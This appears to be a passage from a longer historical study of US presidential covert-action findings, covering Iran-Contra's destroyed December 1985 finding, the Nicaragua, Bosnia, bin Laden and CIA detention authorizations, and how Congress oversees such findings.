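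Two days later, Poindexter told congressional leaders much the same story. When Senator Robert Byrd asked about the first contacts, Poindexter said they took place in 1985 but that there had been "no transfer of material" while officials assessed the contact and issued a finding. The January finding was genuine, and Reagan had signed it before the direct American sales began. By starting his account with that finding, Poindexter could make the whole operation appear authorized in advance.

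In an address to the country on November 13, Reagan denied that the arms were ransom and gave four goals: a new relationship with Iran, an honorable end to its war with Iraq, an end to state-sponsored terrorism, and the return of the hostages. The speech was close enough to the January finding to sound consistent with it, but it omitted one of the finding's purposes, gathering intelligence, and added the goal of ending the war. The finding mentioned Iraq only in connection with arms that would help Iranian moderates show they could defend their country. The December finding would have been much harder to reconcile with the speech because its only subject was hostage rescue.

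At a press conference on November 19, reporters asked Reagan whether the United States had been involved only in shipments that followed the January finding. He answered, "That's right." Immediately afterward, his aides issued a correction in his name acknowledging that a third country had taken part.

Meanwhile, officials were rewriting the record. The CIA had compiled a chronology that the Independent Counsel judged reasonably accurate, except that it omitted the money for the contras. Early NSC versions also described the HAWK shipment relatively truthfully. But during the week of November 17, McFarlane, Poindexter, North and others moved first towards omitting the shipment, and then towards claiming that the government had believed the plane was carrying oil-drilling parts, the cover story the planners had agreed on a year earlier. North also altered older papers on the contras, including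 his memorandum of March 16, 1985, on how to sustain the rebels if Congress refused them money. Both the original and the altered version of that memorandum survive.

On November 20, officials met in Poindexter's office to prepare Casey's testimony to the intelligence committees. In its draft, the CIA stated that it had been told the cargo was drilling equipment. According to *Iran-Contra Affair*, North proposed the broader claim that "no one in the U.S. Government" had known about the missiles at the time, and the officials accepted it.

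### The destruction of the December finding

Poindexter briefed members of both intelligence committees on the morning of November 21. He told them that the United States had not learned of the HAWK transfer until January 1986, and that he had heard only the day before that someone might have known earlier. He promised the senators he would look into the facts.

Later that morning, Reagan authorized Attorney General Edwin Meese to conduct an inquiry. In the early afternoon, Meese telephoned Poindexter to say that his staff would come to examine the files, and Poindexter asked Thompson to collect them. According to Poindexter, Thompson brought in the material on Iran, took out the December finding and remarked, "They'll have a field day with this." Poindexter read the finding, tore it up and put the pieces in the burn basket behind his desk. He testified that the finding was "politically embarrassing"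 because it made the whole initiative look like a trade of arms for hostages.

Poindexter's claim that the December finding was narrow and poorly staffed may be true, but it does not justify destroying the document. He could have kept it and added a note explaining what it lacked. The January finding already gave the broader account, and anyone with both documents could have seen how the stated purpose had changed. The December finding also showed that officials had known about the HAWK shipment in 1985. Poindexter had denied this to Congress on the day he destroyed the finding, and his concern about an incomplete reason does not account for that conflict.

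All three findings had been in the same envelope for much of 1986, and Poindexter is known to have torn up only the one that contradicted the public story. He had practical reasons to keep the January 17 finding, since three CIA officials had seen it, Casey had asked for a copy, and Poindexter had already based his briefings on it. Even so, the episode shows a problem with multiplying a record's chance of survival by its chance of contradicting a false account. That calculation assumes the two are independent, but people have the strongest motive to destroy the records that would contradict them most clearly.

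Although the finding embarrassed the president politically, destroying it also gave up a possible legal advantage. In July 1987, Yanagida advised that a signed copy would have helped the White House show that Reagan had approved the 1985 shipments as covert actions. She considered it "unhelpful" that the finding did not mention better relations with Iran, which the administration had long claimed as a key objective.

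### The records that contradicted the story

The claim that no one in the government had known about the HAWKs lasted only a few hours. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, learned what Casey planned to say and warned the White House that Shultz remembered otherwise. Shultz's assistant, Charles Hill, had made a note of a conversation with McFarlane on November 18, 1985, and it contained the word "HAWKS". Sofaer told the Justice Department that he would leave the government if Casey gave the testimony as drafted, and that a senior State Department official would have to contradict Casey.

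Officials removed the sentence. Hill's note worked because it was specific, Poindexter's office did not control it, and the man who knew of it was prepared to act. But the account Casey gave the committees the next day was still not honest. He told them that the airline's crew had been told the cargo was drilling parts, and gave no sign that CIA and NSC staff had known it was missiles.

Electronic messages damaged Poindexter's defense. He testified that he had forgotten about the HAWK shipment when he briefed Congress. But North had written to him before and after the flight about the difficulties of arranging it and the Iranians' reasons for rejecting the missiles. Some of these messages went through PROFS, the White House's internal message system. Poindexter routinely erased his messages, but neither he nor North realized that copies remained on the system's backups, where investigators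 found them.

Weinberger's handwritten notes describe the meeting of December 7, 1985, at which he argued that the sales would be illegal. Reagan replied that he could answer charges of illegality but not the charge that "big strong President Reagan passed up chance to free hostages". This is some of the clearest evidence of Reagan's actual reason for the sales, because he gave it when an adviser challenged him. Shultz remembered a similar remark. Reagan no longer recalled the conversation when Walsh interviewed him in 1992, but he said that it sounded like something he would have said.

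Other notes emerged too late to have much effect. Several officials had written down what Poindexter said at the meetings of November 1986 and then withheld their notes from investigators. Independent Counsel Lawrence Walsh called the notes evidence of an effort to cover up Reagan's approval of the 1985 sales. By the time he obtained them, memories had faded and the statute of limitations was running out.

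On November 22, Meese's aides found in North's files the memorandum that exposed the diversion of money to the contras. North had written it in April 1986 under the title "Release of American Hostages in Beirut". He had been shredding papers, and no one knows why he missed this one. According to the joint committees' findings, excerpted in the Los Angeles Times (1987), North said he had sent Poindexter five or six such memoranda asking for Reagan's approval. Poindexter did not remember receiving any, and investigators found only one.

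By comparison, the destruction of the December finding was fairly effective. The CIA still had its draft, but an unsigned draft could not prove that the president had signed the finding. Thompson told congressional investigators in April 1987 that he had never seen such a finding, and that it sounded as though it "didn't go anywhere". The following month, Poindexter, testifying under an immunity order, became the first witness to reveal that he had destroyed it. Thompson then remembered seeing him tear up a document. Without Poindexter's testimony, investigators might never have established what happened to the finding.

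### Reagan's changing recollections

The Tower Board tried to find out whether Reagan had approved Israel's TOW shipments in advance. On January 26, 1987, he told the board he had approved a shipment sometime in August 1985, which matched McFarlane's testimony. On February 11, after discussing the matter with his chief of staff, Donald Regan, he said he did not recall giving advance approval and that the shipment had surprised him. He then wrote to the board that he had let himself "be influenced by others' recollections, not my own", and concluded, "I don't remember -- period".

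His account of the HAWK shipment also changed. He first told the board that he had objected to it and that the missiles had gone back to Israel as a result. At the second interview, he did not remember any conversation about the shipment or anything about its return.

Reagan wrote in the same letter that he had no personal notes to help him with the August decision. But his diary contained an entry for August 23, 1985, about a call from McFarlane. It mentions an Iranian who might deliver some or all of the hostages and "a few decisions to make about a few points". Walsh thought the entry suggested that Reagan had approved the TOW shipment, but it does not mention missiles or record what he decided. The board, which had excerpts from the diary, could not establish conclusively whether he had approved the shipment, though it thought that before the first shipment he had "most likely" agreed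 to replace Israel's missiles.

Walsh, the Independent Counsel, found facts suggesting that Reagan had knowingly gone along with the cover-up. But he also concluded that Reagan "had convinced himself that he was not trading arms for hostages", so not all of this was necessarily lying. Hill's notes support that conclusion. According to them, Shultz confronted Reagan on November 20, 1986, about McFarlane's report of the HAWK shipment. Reagan said that he had known about it, "but that wasn't arms for hostages!" Shultz told him that "no one looking at the record will believe that". Four days later, according to the notes, Reagan was angry and certain that he was right.

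If Reagan sincerely believed his account, a better record would not have deterred him from giving it. It might have corrected his memory of the facts, such as which shipments he had approved, but it was less likely to change his view of what those facts meant. In late 1987, he gave sworn written answers about the unsigned December draft. He said he had no memory of signing such a finding, but believed he would have understood it to cover both the recovery of the hostages and a dialogue with moderate Iranian leaders. The draft covered only hostage rescue, so Reagan was reading the broader purpose back into it.

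### The legal arguments and their outcome

Once the sales were public, government lawyers had to explain how the HAWK shipment could have been legal without a written finding. Charles Cooper, an assistant attorney general, argued in December 1986 that Reagan had authorized the shipment orally beforehand and that this was enough under Hughes-Ryan. The State Department's lawyers also held that a finding did not have to be in writing. That reading of the statute was defensible until 1991, but it did not resolve the conflict with Reagan's own directive, NSDD 159.

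Sporkin defended the retroactive document on similar grounds, testifying that a president who authorizes something orally ought to be able to "finish up the paperwork" three weeks later. But when the only written evidence of an approval dates from after the event, it cannot show whether the president made the decision beforehand or endorsed the action later. The draft's ratifying clause did not identify any decision Reagan had made before the flight.

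The legal defense of the 1985 shipments was a later justification. *Executive Summary*, from Walsh's final report, calls it "post hoc" and contrasts it with the advice Reagan received at the time. Weinberger, a lawyer, told Reagan in 1985 that the shipments were illegal. Lawyers in the Defense Department and the White House counsel's office agreed once they learned of the shipments.

The administration also had to justify not notifying Congress for ten months. The law still required it to give notice "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Before Reagan signed the January finding, Meese had advised him that he could withhold notice from every member of Congress. The administration later argued that the hostages' lives were at risk, so notice would not be "timely" until they were safe.

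On that reading, the deadline depended on the operation's success. Because hostages were still captive in November 1986, the duty to inform Congress would not yet have arisen, and it might never have arisen if the effort had kept failing. The president could have put off explaining the delay for just as long. Walsh thought a more straightforward reading was that the president had to give timely notice to at least the Gang of Eight. But CIA lawyers had held a view like Meese's before the affair, so Walsh decided he could not treat it as frivolous in a criminal case.

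None of Hughes-Ryan, the notice law or the presidential directives carried criminal penalties. Walsh did not charge Reagan because he could not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Reagan had known about the criminal acts or had deliberately made false statements. He also decided not to prosecute Thompson, although *Paul B. Thompson* describes the evidence for a possible case of false statements and obstruction as strong.

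The prosecutions that went ahead mostly concerned lying to Congress and obstructing its inquiries, and few of the penalties lasted. A jury convicted North on three counts, but an appeals court set the verdicts aside because testimony he had given Congress under immunity might have influenced the trial. Poindexter's convictions were also overturned on appeal. A grand jury indicted Weinberger in June 1992 for obstruction, perjury and false statements, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned him that Christmas Eve, less than two weeks before his trial. Poindexter and North had lost their jobs when the diversion became public, but anyone considering giving a false account could reasonably have concluded that the legal risk was small.

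A Republican minority on the joint committees blamed many of the mistakes on the continuing struggle between Congress and the president over foreign policy. They agreed that the administration had been too secretive about the Iran initiative, but attributed this to past leaks and a legitimate fear of more. Representative Dick Cheney, one of the dissenters, argued that Congress deserved major blame for intruding on the president's territory, according to the National Security Archive. A fear of congressional leaks could explain why Reagan ordered Casey not to report the January finding, but not why Poindexter hid the December finding from the secretary of state, refused the CIA a copy, and destroyed the original after newspapers had reported the operation.

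## Four other covert programs and what their papers settled

Poindexter destroyed the December 1985 finding because it contradicted the White House's story about Iran. Presidential documents did survive from the war in Nicaragua, the hunt for Osama bin Laden and the CIA's detention program, but people still disagreed about what the president had approved. In the Bosnian case, officials took care not to write the decision down.

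### Nicaragua: a purpose that fitted almost any operation

On December 1, 1981, Ronald Reagan signed a one-page finding on Nicaragua, where the left-wing Sandinista movement had taken power in 1979. *Finding Pursuant to Section 662 of The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961* (Reagan, 1981) gives the operation's scope as "Central America" and says its purpose was to "support and conduct" paramilitary operations against Nicaragua. Censors blacked out three passages before releasing the text, and the remaining text describes an activity but not what it was meant to achieve.

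Outside the finding, the administration told Congress that its aim in arming the contra rebels was to stop weapons from reaching guerrillas in El Salvador. The contras themselves said they meant to overthrow the Nicaraguan government.

Officials who knew the finding soon disagreed about what it covered. In April 1982 Edén Pastora, a hero of the Sandinista revolution who had broken with the movement, declared war on it. He insisted on fighting in southern Nicaragua, although El Salvador lies to the north. According to *Iran-Contra Affair*, the CIA's deputy director, Bobby Inman, thought the finding did not authorize support for Pastora. Donald Gregg, who handled covert action for the NSC staff, agreed and drafted a new finding that July. Poindexter, then a military adviser at the White House, wrote that the existing finding already covered this support, though "maybe it would be good to get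 a confirmation". Reagan never approved Gregg's draft, but the CIA supported Pastora anyway.

The finding gave Inman and Gregg a basis for objecting, but it had too little detail to prove them right. Gregg understood its rationale to be striking at the Cuban presence in Nicaragua. US Foreign Policy Perspective's *Nicaragua 1982-88*, an online history, quotes similar language from a program that Reagan approved in late 1981. The history also attributes to the finding the words "to facilitate" a new regime in Nicaragua, which do not appear in the released text. If those words are in the redacted passages, the administration was more candid in the finding than in its public account.

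In December 1982 Congress made the program's legality depend on its purpose. The first Boland Amendment, which the House passed by 411 to 0, barred the CIA from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". The administration could still fund the contras if it gave a different purpose, so it now had a strong reason to keep citing arms shipments.

In July 1983 the House tested that stated reason by voting, 228 to 195, to end support for paramilitary operations in Nicaragua and give Central American governments $80 million to stop the flow of arms. The administration strongly opposed the bill. Officials may have believed that rebels could stop the weapons better than neighboring governments could. Even so, their opposition is better evidence of their actual reason than the finding is, because the bill would have funded the purpose they had claimed.

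The Senate Intelligence Committee instead demanded a new finding before it would vote for more aid. The CIA's director, William Casey, discussed drafts with senior senators, and lawyers from several departments reviewed the text. Reagan signed it on September 19, 1983. According to *Iran-Contra Affair*, Casey told him that it reflected a "change of objectives". The program would now also press the Sandinistas to negotiate a treaty with their neighbors. The National Security Archive emphasizes what stayed the same. It says the finding defined support for the contras as a broad "interdiction" operation, in language deliberately vague enough to justify violent action by the contras and the CIA.

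Broad wording appealed to the administration because it made it much harder to accuse anyone of exceeding the program's limits. *More Aid to Nicaraguan Rebels Backed*, a press report from the time in the CIA's files, quotes an official who complained that "we were always being questioned" about whether the program had gone too far. He said the new version was not limited to intercepting arms.

In memoranda over the following months, Oliver North repeatedly wrote that the attacks he recommended fell within the September finding. He discussed destroying fuel supplies and reducing the mobility of Sandinista troops, but said little about negotiations or arms shipments. The joint committees blamed the finding's "essential ambiguity", since a raid can both push a government toward negotiations and help to defeat it. In January 1984 Reagan and his advisers adopted a recommendation to "bring the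 Nicaragua situation to a head" that year, which the finding also did not rule out.

The papers show that the stated purpose kept changing. A document list from Brown University describes four findings. In March 1981, Reagan authorized action against "foreign-sponsored subversion and terrorism" in Central America. Further findings followed in December 1981 and September 1983, and in January 1986 he signed one meant to make the Sandinistas stop turning Nicaragua into a communist state. Because each finding is dated, nobody could plausibly claim that the 1986 purpose had been the official one in 1981. But the released findings cannot show whether Reagan wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas all along, so investigators had to rely on minutes, memoranda and his administration's choices.

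### Bosnia: a decision kept off paper

By 1994 Bosnia's Muslim-led government was losing ground to better-armed Serb forces. The United States had promised to uphold a United Nations arms embargo on the region, and it was also trying to isolate Iran. That April, President Franjo Tudjman of Croatia asked how the United States would react if he let arms for Bosnia, mostly Iranian, pass through his country. President Bill Clinton decided that the US ambassador, Peter Galbraith, should reply that he had "no instructions". Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, later said that he and his colleagues had expected and intended this answer to let the arms through.

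The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Actions Regarding Iranian and Other Arms Transfers to the Bosnian Army* (1996) describes how officials avoided leaving a record. A State Department official gave Galbraith his orders by telephone. Lake told another envoy, Charles Redman, that they need not send a cable about the meeting with Tudjman. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, later said that Galbraith could send one once a colleague had got back to him, but the colleague never did. Galbraith also asked for written orders through Jenonne Walker of the NSC staff. According to her testimony, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Closer U.S. Role Seen on Bosnia-Iran Arms Pipeline*, Lake's deputy Samuel Berger replied, "He is not going to get his instructions in writing."

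Lake had a serious reason for this. He feared that a leak would lead European governments to withdraw their peacekeepers from Bosnia, and that it might widen the war. The committee accepted that the policy had avoided those results, but thought officials could have adequately protected a written record.

The only detailed account of how the policy was carried out came from Galbraith, the man most exposed if it went wrong. On May 6, at his deputy's suggestion, he wrote a memorandum for his own files, which the deputy countersigned. It recorded Galbraith's warning to Talbott that the Croatians would take anything short of an objection as "a US green light".

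After the Los Angeles Times revealed the policy in April 1996, Congress asked whether it had been a covert action, which would have required a finding. The White House counsel had already decided that it was not, after consulting the chairman of a presidential oversight board. The board had investigated from November 1994 to May 1995 without reaching firm conclusions about what had happened.

The Senate committee could not agree on whether the exchange with Tudjman was a covert action. It concluded that the exchange was not traditional diplomatic activity, which the law exempts, because the American answer to him contradicted the stated policy on Iran and tolerated violations of an embargo that the United States was bound to obey. An ambassador had also been told not to report a conversation with a head of state. But an activity is a covert action only if the government intends to influence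 conditions abroad, and the members disagreed about whether it had that intent.

Those who doubted that it was a covert action could point out that Croatia, Bosnia and Iran all had their own reasons for wanting the shipments, and that Tudjman had asked only whether Washington would object. But Galbraith had told him to pay attention to what he had not said, and Redman had told him that the United States did not want to have to say no. Classified papers that the Los Angeles Times obtained after the committee reported add to the case for American influence. In a cable sent before Clinton decided, Galbraith wrote, "Our views are likely to be decisive." He added that without an answer Croatia's prime minister might cancel a trip to Tehran to arrange the shipments. The cable shows what Galbraith believed and told Washington, but it does not prove that Clinton agreed with him.

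Three Democratic senators, John Glenn, Richard Bryan and Bob Graham, dissented. They said the evidence clearly showed there had been no covert action, because passing messages through an ambassador is ordinary diplomacy. Senator John Kerry also thought there had been none. In the House, a Republican-led subcommittee believed there may have been an unauthorized covert action. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Calls for Perjury Probe of Clinton Aides* reported that the subcommittee also asked the Justice Department to investigate whether diplomats had lied under oath. The subcommittee's Democrats replied that "no covert actions took place" and called the referral a campaign maneuver, a month before the presidential election.

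Politics probably explains some of this disagreement. But the legal test also depended on intent, and nobody had recorded the government's intent when Clinton made the decision. A short note of what he expected the answer to achieve would have helped, even if his lawyers were right that he did not need a finding.

The silence caused trouble inside the government long before Congress heard of the policy. Talbott testified that he had explained "the essence" of the decision to the CIA's director, James Woolsey, in May 1994, but Woolsey testified that no one ever told him policy had changed. CIA officers began to suspect that American diplomats were running an illegal operation and reported on the diplomats' activities. In February 1996 the NSC's press office prepared a statement that the United States had "always" made clear that it expected other countries to respect the embargo. The statement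 was false, but its drafters may not have known that, and they had no file to check. The committee listed it among the unintended results of secrecy.

The government handled similar questions better in 1995, when officials labeled proposals for secret aid to Bosnia as covert action and sent them through a regular review, which rejected them. In 1994, officials had not thought of "no instructions" as covert action, so they felt no legal duty to keep records or consult lawyers.

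The duty to write a finding therefore depends on how officials classify an action, and they may prefer a classification that doesn't require one. In September 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Secret Debate on Bosnia*, State Department lawyers studied how the United States could encourage other countries to arm Bosnia without notifying Congress of a covert action. Lake and Secretary of State Warren Christopher turned the idea down. Some executive branch officials also argued that asking another country to act was not covert action, because in 1991 Congress had dropped a clause that would have counted such requests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rejected that reading. It recommended that the executive branch make a written record of every significant foreign policy decision, which would require a record whether or not officials classified the decision as covert action.

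### Bin Laden: one president, several sets of instructions

In the fall of 1997, CIA officers sketched a plan for Afghan tribesmen to capture Osama bin Laden and hand him over for trial. The agency dropped it the next spring. After al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa in August 1998, Clinton revived the plan by signing a MON. *Covert Action*, a section of the official report on the September 11 attacks, says this MON let the tribesmen use force to capture bin Laden and authorized the CIA to attack him "in other ways". Clinton changed the instructions several times over the next year.

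| MON | Who would act | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | Afghan tribesmen | Force in an operation to capture bin Laden |
| December 1998 | The same tribesmen | Killing him if capture was not feasible |
| February 1999 | The Northern Alliance, an Afghan faction at war with the Taliban | Less clear wording than in December |
| July 1999 | Other partners | Force only in an operation to capture him |

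Clinton and Berger, who had succeeded Lake as national security adviser, told the 9/11 Commission that the president's intent in these orders had been clear and that he wanted bin Laden dead. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told the commission that, with one exception, the orders allowed the agency to kill bin Laden only in the course of trying to capture him. Tenet's managers, field officers and lawyers had understood the orders the same way.

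The documents rule out the extreme version of each account. The December MON contradicts the claim that Clinton never approved killing bin Laden, but it did not simply order his death. Tenet's later instructions to the field said that the United States preferred capture. The tribesmen could not kill bin Laden if he surrendered, and the CIA would not pay them if they broke the rules. They answered that they would do their best to take him alive.

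The drafters had reason to be careful, because an executive order bans assassination. The administration's lawyers held that killing someone who posed an imminent threat was self-defense. A president might therefore have signed exactly this text whether he wanted bin Laden dead or would have preferred a trial.

Very few people could compare the versions. Berger had the NSC's lawyer tell four senior officials about the December MON, and none of them could keep a copy. Two months later the CIA asked for the same authority for the Northern Alliance. In the draft, Clinton crossed out key words he had approved in December and put in more ambiguous ones, but the draft did not record his reason. When the commission asked him why, he could not remember, and none of the other people it interviewed knew.

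Later drafters went back to the narrower wording of August 1998. In December 1999, the NSC staff sent the CIA a new draft with a covering memorandum that cited the August 1998 and July 1999 MONs as precedents, but not the one from December 1998. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the disagreement was understandable, given this return to the older language and how closely held the December 1998 document was.

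In Nicaragua, a single finding was loose enough to cover almost anything. Most of the bin Laden MONs, by contrast, set a fairly definite rule, but the rules differed, and officials could not easily tell which one applied to whom. Each later MON could have stated whether the December permission still stood.

By the time the commission asked, both sides also had something to defend, which gave the White House reason to remember a firm order and the CIA reason to remember a restrictive one. Neither side was necessarily lying, since most of the people involved had never seen all the documents. The commission could establish what Clinton had signed and when, but it had to take his word for what he had wanted.

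### CIA detention: from holding prisoners to interrogating them

On September 17, 2001, six days after the attacks, President George W. Bush signed a MON that let the CIA capture and detain people who posed a continuing, serious threat of violence or death to Americans or American interests, or who were planning terrorist activities. Much of what the public knows about the document comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA detention and interrogation. The committee's Democratic majority produced the study and published its summary in December 2014. Republican members disputed many of its conclusions.

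According to the study, the MON gave the CIA unprecedented authority and wide discretion over whom to hold and for how long. The MON did not mention interrogation or coercive techniques. Less than a year later, CIA interrogators waterboarded a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah.

The CIA's early planning suggests that officials did not at first read the MON as permission for this. The study reports that in November 2001, CIA headquarters decided that any detention site would have to meet American standards for prisoners of war, and that interrogators could use the kinds of methods US courts accepted as lawful. Later that month, the agency's lawyers circulated a draft on the law against torture and possible defenses for officers who broke it.

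Approval for the harsher methods came through a different process. On August 1, 2002, the Justice Department advised that a list of techniques, including waterboarding, would be lawful. The next day, according to CIA records cited in the study, an NSC lawyer told Tenet's office that the president would not be briefed but that Tenet had policy approval to use them. A legal opinion that officials may do something does not show that the president decided they should, as a finding or a MON is meant to.

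In its written reply, the CIA conceded that its records of what it had told the president were incomplete. It pointed to Bush's memoir, in which he wrote that he had discussed the techniques with Tenet in 2002 and approved them. But the study's summary cites John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer at the time, who believed that Bush had not known about the techniques in 2002 and 2003. Investigators therefore had to choose between memoirs to decide whether the president had known. The Church Committee had similarly relied on what witnesses remembered or assumed about the plots against Castro.

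The CIA's reading is much more plausible for ordinary questioning than for waterboarding. A government that detains suspected terrorists will naturally want to question them, and few people would expect that to need separate authorization. One could also argue that interrogation needed no finding at all, because the statute's definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. But coercion brought legal and diplomatic risks of its own, and nothing in the study's account of the MON suggests that Bush weighed them when he signed it.

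The MON was more useful on the question of whom the CIA could hold, because it set a standard for detention. The study compared that standard with the agency's files and found that at least 26 of 119 known prisoners had not met it. One was a man with an intellectual disability whom the CIA held only to put pressure on a relative. The CIA admitted that it had made mistakes in the program and had been unprepared to run it. The MON did not mention interrogation, so officials could treat the authority to detain as covering it without contradicting the text.

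### The programs that stay secret

These cases became known because something went wrong or somebody talked. Newspapers exposed the Nicaraguan operation within months, and the uproar over the harbor mining brought further scrutiny. A leak revealed the Bosnia decision. The bin Laden MONs came out because a commission was investigating the deaths of almost 3,000 people. The Senate studied the detention program after years of press reports and controversy.

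A program that nobody exposed would probably look different. Daugherty (2004), in *Executive Secrets*, argues that the public hears far more about the CIA's failures than about its successes. Daugherty was a longtime CIA officer who wrote partly to defend the agency's reputation, but the point does not depend on his view of the CIA. People have little reason to publish the finding for an operation that stays secret and causes no dispute. Some unseen findings may be precise and closely followed, while others may contain false reasons that no one has checked. Because the number of findings and their outcomes are secret, the known cases can show some ways the system fails but not how often it does.

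The problem remains after declassification. The Clinton Presidential Library's *Declassified Documents Concerning Usama bin Ladin* contains a memorandum to the president and two NSC emails that an archivist can connect to the September 11 report because the report cites them, but interest in the failure preceded their declassification. At the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, a folder on terrorism findings from 1984 and 1985 was still missing its most relevant papers when archivists processed it in 2014. The withdrawal sheets list a finding of August 1985, papers on its scope and an undated, three-page paper called "Use of language in finding". That last paper would interest anyone studying how officials word findings, but the archivists withheld it as classified.

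Censorship can also make a released finding look vaguer than the original. The released text of Reagan's 1981 finding has three deletions in its statement of purpose, but members of the intelligence committees may have had a fuller version. By contrast, even a complete, uncensored set of the findings Clinton signed would contain no record of the decision to let the Iranian arms through to Bosnia.

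## What Congress does with the findings it receives

Members of Congress who receive a finding can question it but cannot stop the president from going ahead. In 1988 the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that a president could carry out a covert action "even in the face of unanimous disapproval" from its members, and that the committee wanted "only an effective voice in the process". How far a finding restrains a president therefore depends on what members can do without a veto and on how much officials tell them.

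### Influence without a veto

Senator Howard Baker pushed Congress to make clear in the 1980 Act that covert actions did not need its approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. Members can still object, ask questions, seek changes, complain to the president and refuse funding.

Refusing money is the strongest of these powers, but it works slowly. The CIA usually starts a new operation with money from a reserve fund that it can spend without asking Congress, and the administration then has to ask Congress each year to refill the fund. The administration must therefore return to the committees to keep funding an operation that runs for years, but a hostage rescue or a few arms shipments can be over before the committees vote.

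The courts have given members of Congress little help. Twelve members sued over the war in Nicaragua, partly under Hughes-Ryan and the Boland Amendment. In 1983 a federal court treated the case as a political question that judges could not decide, according to an annotated copy of the oversight law in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Counterterrorism/War Powers Resolution Meeting* (1985) folder.

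Presidents still have practical reasons to heed the committees' objections. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a 2019 guide for members, quotes L. Britt Snider, a former CIA inspector general, who thought an administration "would have to think twice" if the committees objected. The administration will want Congress on its side if the operation fails or leaks, and will need the committees' support for funding if it lasts more than a year. Members are also likely to predict the public's reaction better than the administration's advisers can.

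These incentives encourage presidents to propose operations that members will tolerate. They also give those who draft findings a reason to choose purposes that members will like. Snider also warned that members who are satisfied with the first briefing on an operation "are apt to devote less attention to it down the road". If they lose interest, perhaps nobody will compare the old finding with what officials say later.

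### Plans that Congress changed or stopped

The Senate committee's own evidence of its influence is encouraging but thin. In a report from the early 1980s, it said it had heard testimony on covert programs before they began, and that officials had modified some of them "to take into account views expressed by the Committee". It did not name the programs or say how large the changes were.

In 1988 the Senate Intelligence Committee added that since 1980 presidents had given prior notice to the committees or the Gang of Eight in every case, including some in which lives were at risk, except the Iran operations. That record is good, but it includes only the operations the committee eventually learned about. Notice of a finding also did not guarantee notice of everything the CIA later did under it.

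Angola is the clearest example of Congress stopping an operation. According to Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history that the CIA published in 2008, President Gerald Ford signed a finding in July 1975 that increased aid to two groups in Angola. The groups were fighting a communist rival for control of the country, which was about to become independent of Portugal. Officials briefed six committees.

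One of the senators they briefed, Dick Clark of Iowa, traveled to Africa that August and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was backing one of the same groups. After press reports, CIA Director William Colby publicly denied that the United States was directly providing weapons. In November he acknowledged in a closed session that the United States was providing arms, in some cases through other governments. Clark proposed a ban on spending for the operation, and Ford signed it into law on February 9, 1976, the first time Congress had ended a covert action by cutting off its funding.

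Clark learned from the briefing that the operation existed, but he discovered the South African connection by going to look. Notice was still valuable because Clark was willing to check what officials had told him.

Congress used its control of money more gradually in Nicaragua. After Reagan signed the new finding that the Senate committee had demanded in 1983, Congress capped spending on the contras at $24 million for the coming year. It also barred the CIA from using its reserve fund to make up any shortfall, so the administration would have to return to Congress if it wanted more.

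In 2004, an objection from Congress may have been enough to change a covert action plan without a vote. That October, Time's *How Much U.S. Help?* reported that a secret finding had proposed a CIA operation to help candidates Washington favored in Iraq's coming elections. A source told the magazine that the aim was to support candidates whose opponents might be getting covert help from countries such as Iran, but not necessarily to rig the vote. Lawmakers from both parties raised questions. According to Rediff's *CIA's Iraq plan shot down* (2004), which drew on American press reports, the administration had to scale the plan back, and Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, "came unglued" when she learned of one part of it.

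The journalist Seymour Hersh later reported that the administration had gone ahead anyway, using retired CIA officers and money that Congress had not necessarily appropriated. According to Democracy Now!, a National Security Council spokesperson denied this and said the administration had withdrawn the proposal because of opposition in Congress. In both accounts, members objected. Hersh relied on unnamed former officials, while the White House had an interest in saying that it had listened and may have had other reasons to drop the plan. The case is reasonable evidence that a finding can provoke resistance before an operation begins, but weaker evidence that the resistance stopped it.

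Other members have wanted to do more than the president proposed. In the 1980s Representative Charles Wilson got a House subcommittee to add $40 million to the program that armed Afghan fighters against Soviet troops, most of it for antiaircraft guns that the CIA thought too hard to move and maintain there. The Nation's *Shaking Up Pandora's Box in Iran* cites another report by Hersh that Congress agreed to fund covert operations to destabilize Iran's leadership. President George W. Bush had described the operations in a finding and asked for up to $400 million. Democrats led both houses at the time.

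Members who do object to a finding can be outvoted. Congress repealed the Angola ban in 1985, and the following March Reagan signed a finding that allowed weapons for one of the groups the ban had cut off. Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, protested that covert action should support a policy the public understood, not change that policy in secret. He proposed barring the aid until Congress had openly debated and approved it, but the House rejected the proposal, 229 to 186. The vote does not mean that oversight had failed, since most members may have found the reasons for the aid convincing.

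### The harbor-mining dispute

In early 1984 the administration doubted that Congress would keep paying for the contras, so it told the CIA to intensify its operations. The new attacks included mining Nicaraguan harbors to deter shipping.

On April 6, while the Senate was considering a request for more money, the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA was responsible for the mining. Barry Goldwater, the Republican who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had supported the program but was surprised. He wrote to CIA Director William Casey that he was "pissed off" and that "this is no way to run a railroad". Four days after the article, the Senate condemned the mining by 84 to 12.

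Casey replied that he had mentioned the mining at two committee hearings and had briefed one member separately. According to Snider, this did not satisfy the committee, because most members considered the mining virtually an act of war and thought he should have drawn far more attention to it. When Casey asked the committee's vice chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, why Goldwater was making such a fuss, Moynihan resigned on television and accused the agency of trying to discredit Goldwater. Casey then formally apologized and conceded that the notice had been inadequate, and Moynihan returned to his post.

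Casey could have mentioned the mining twice without Goldwater noticing. A transcript cannot show that members understood the importance of what an official told them. A separate written notice, with a date and a plain description of the mining, would have made it much harder for Casey to obscure the news or for a senator to overlook it.

The committee tried to fix this by agreement. On June 6, 1984, Casey signed procedures, with Reagan's approval, under which a step within an existing program could require separate prior notice. The Senate Intelligence Committee listed the factors that could make a step significant enough to require it: political sensitivity, the potential for adverse consequences, the effect on the program's scope, the involvement of US personnel, and approval by the president or by anyone more senior than usual. Several of these factors would have applied to the mining.

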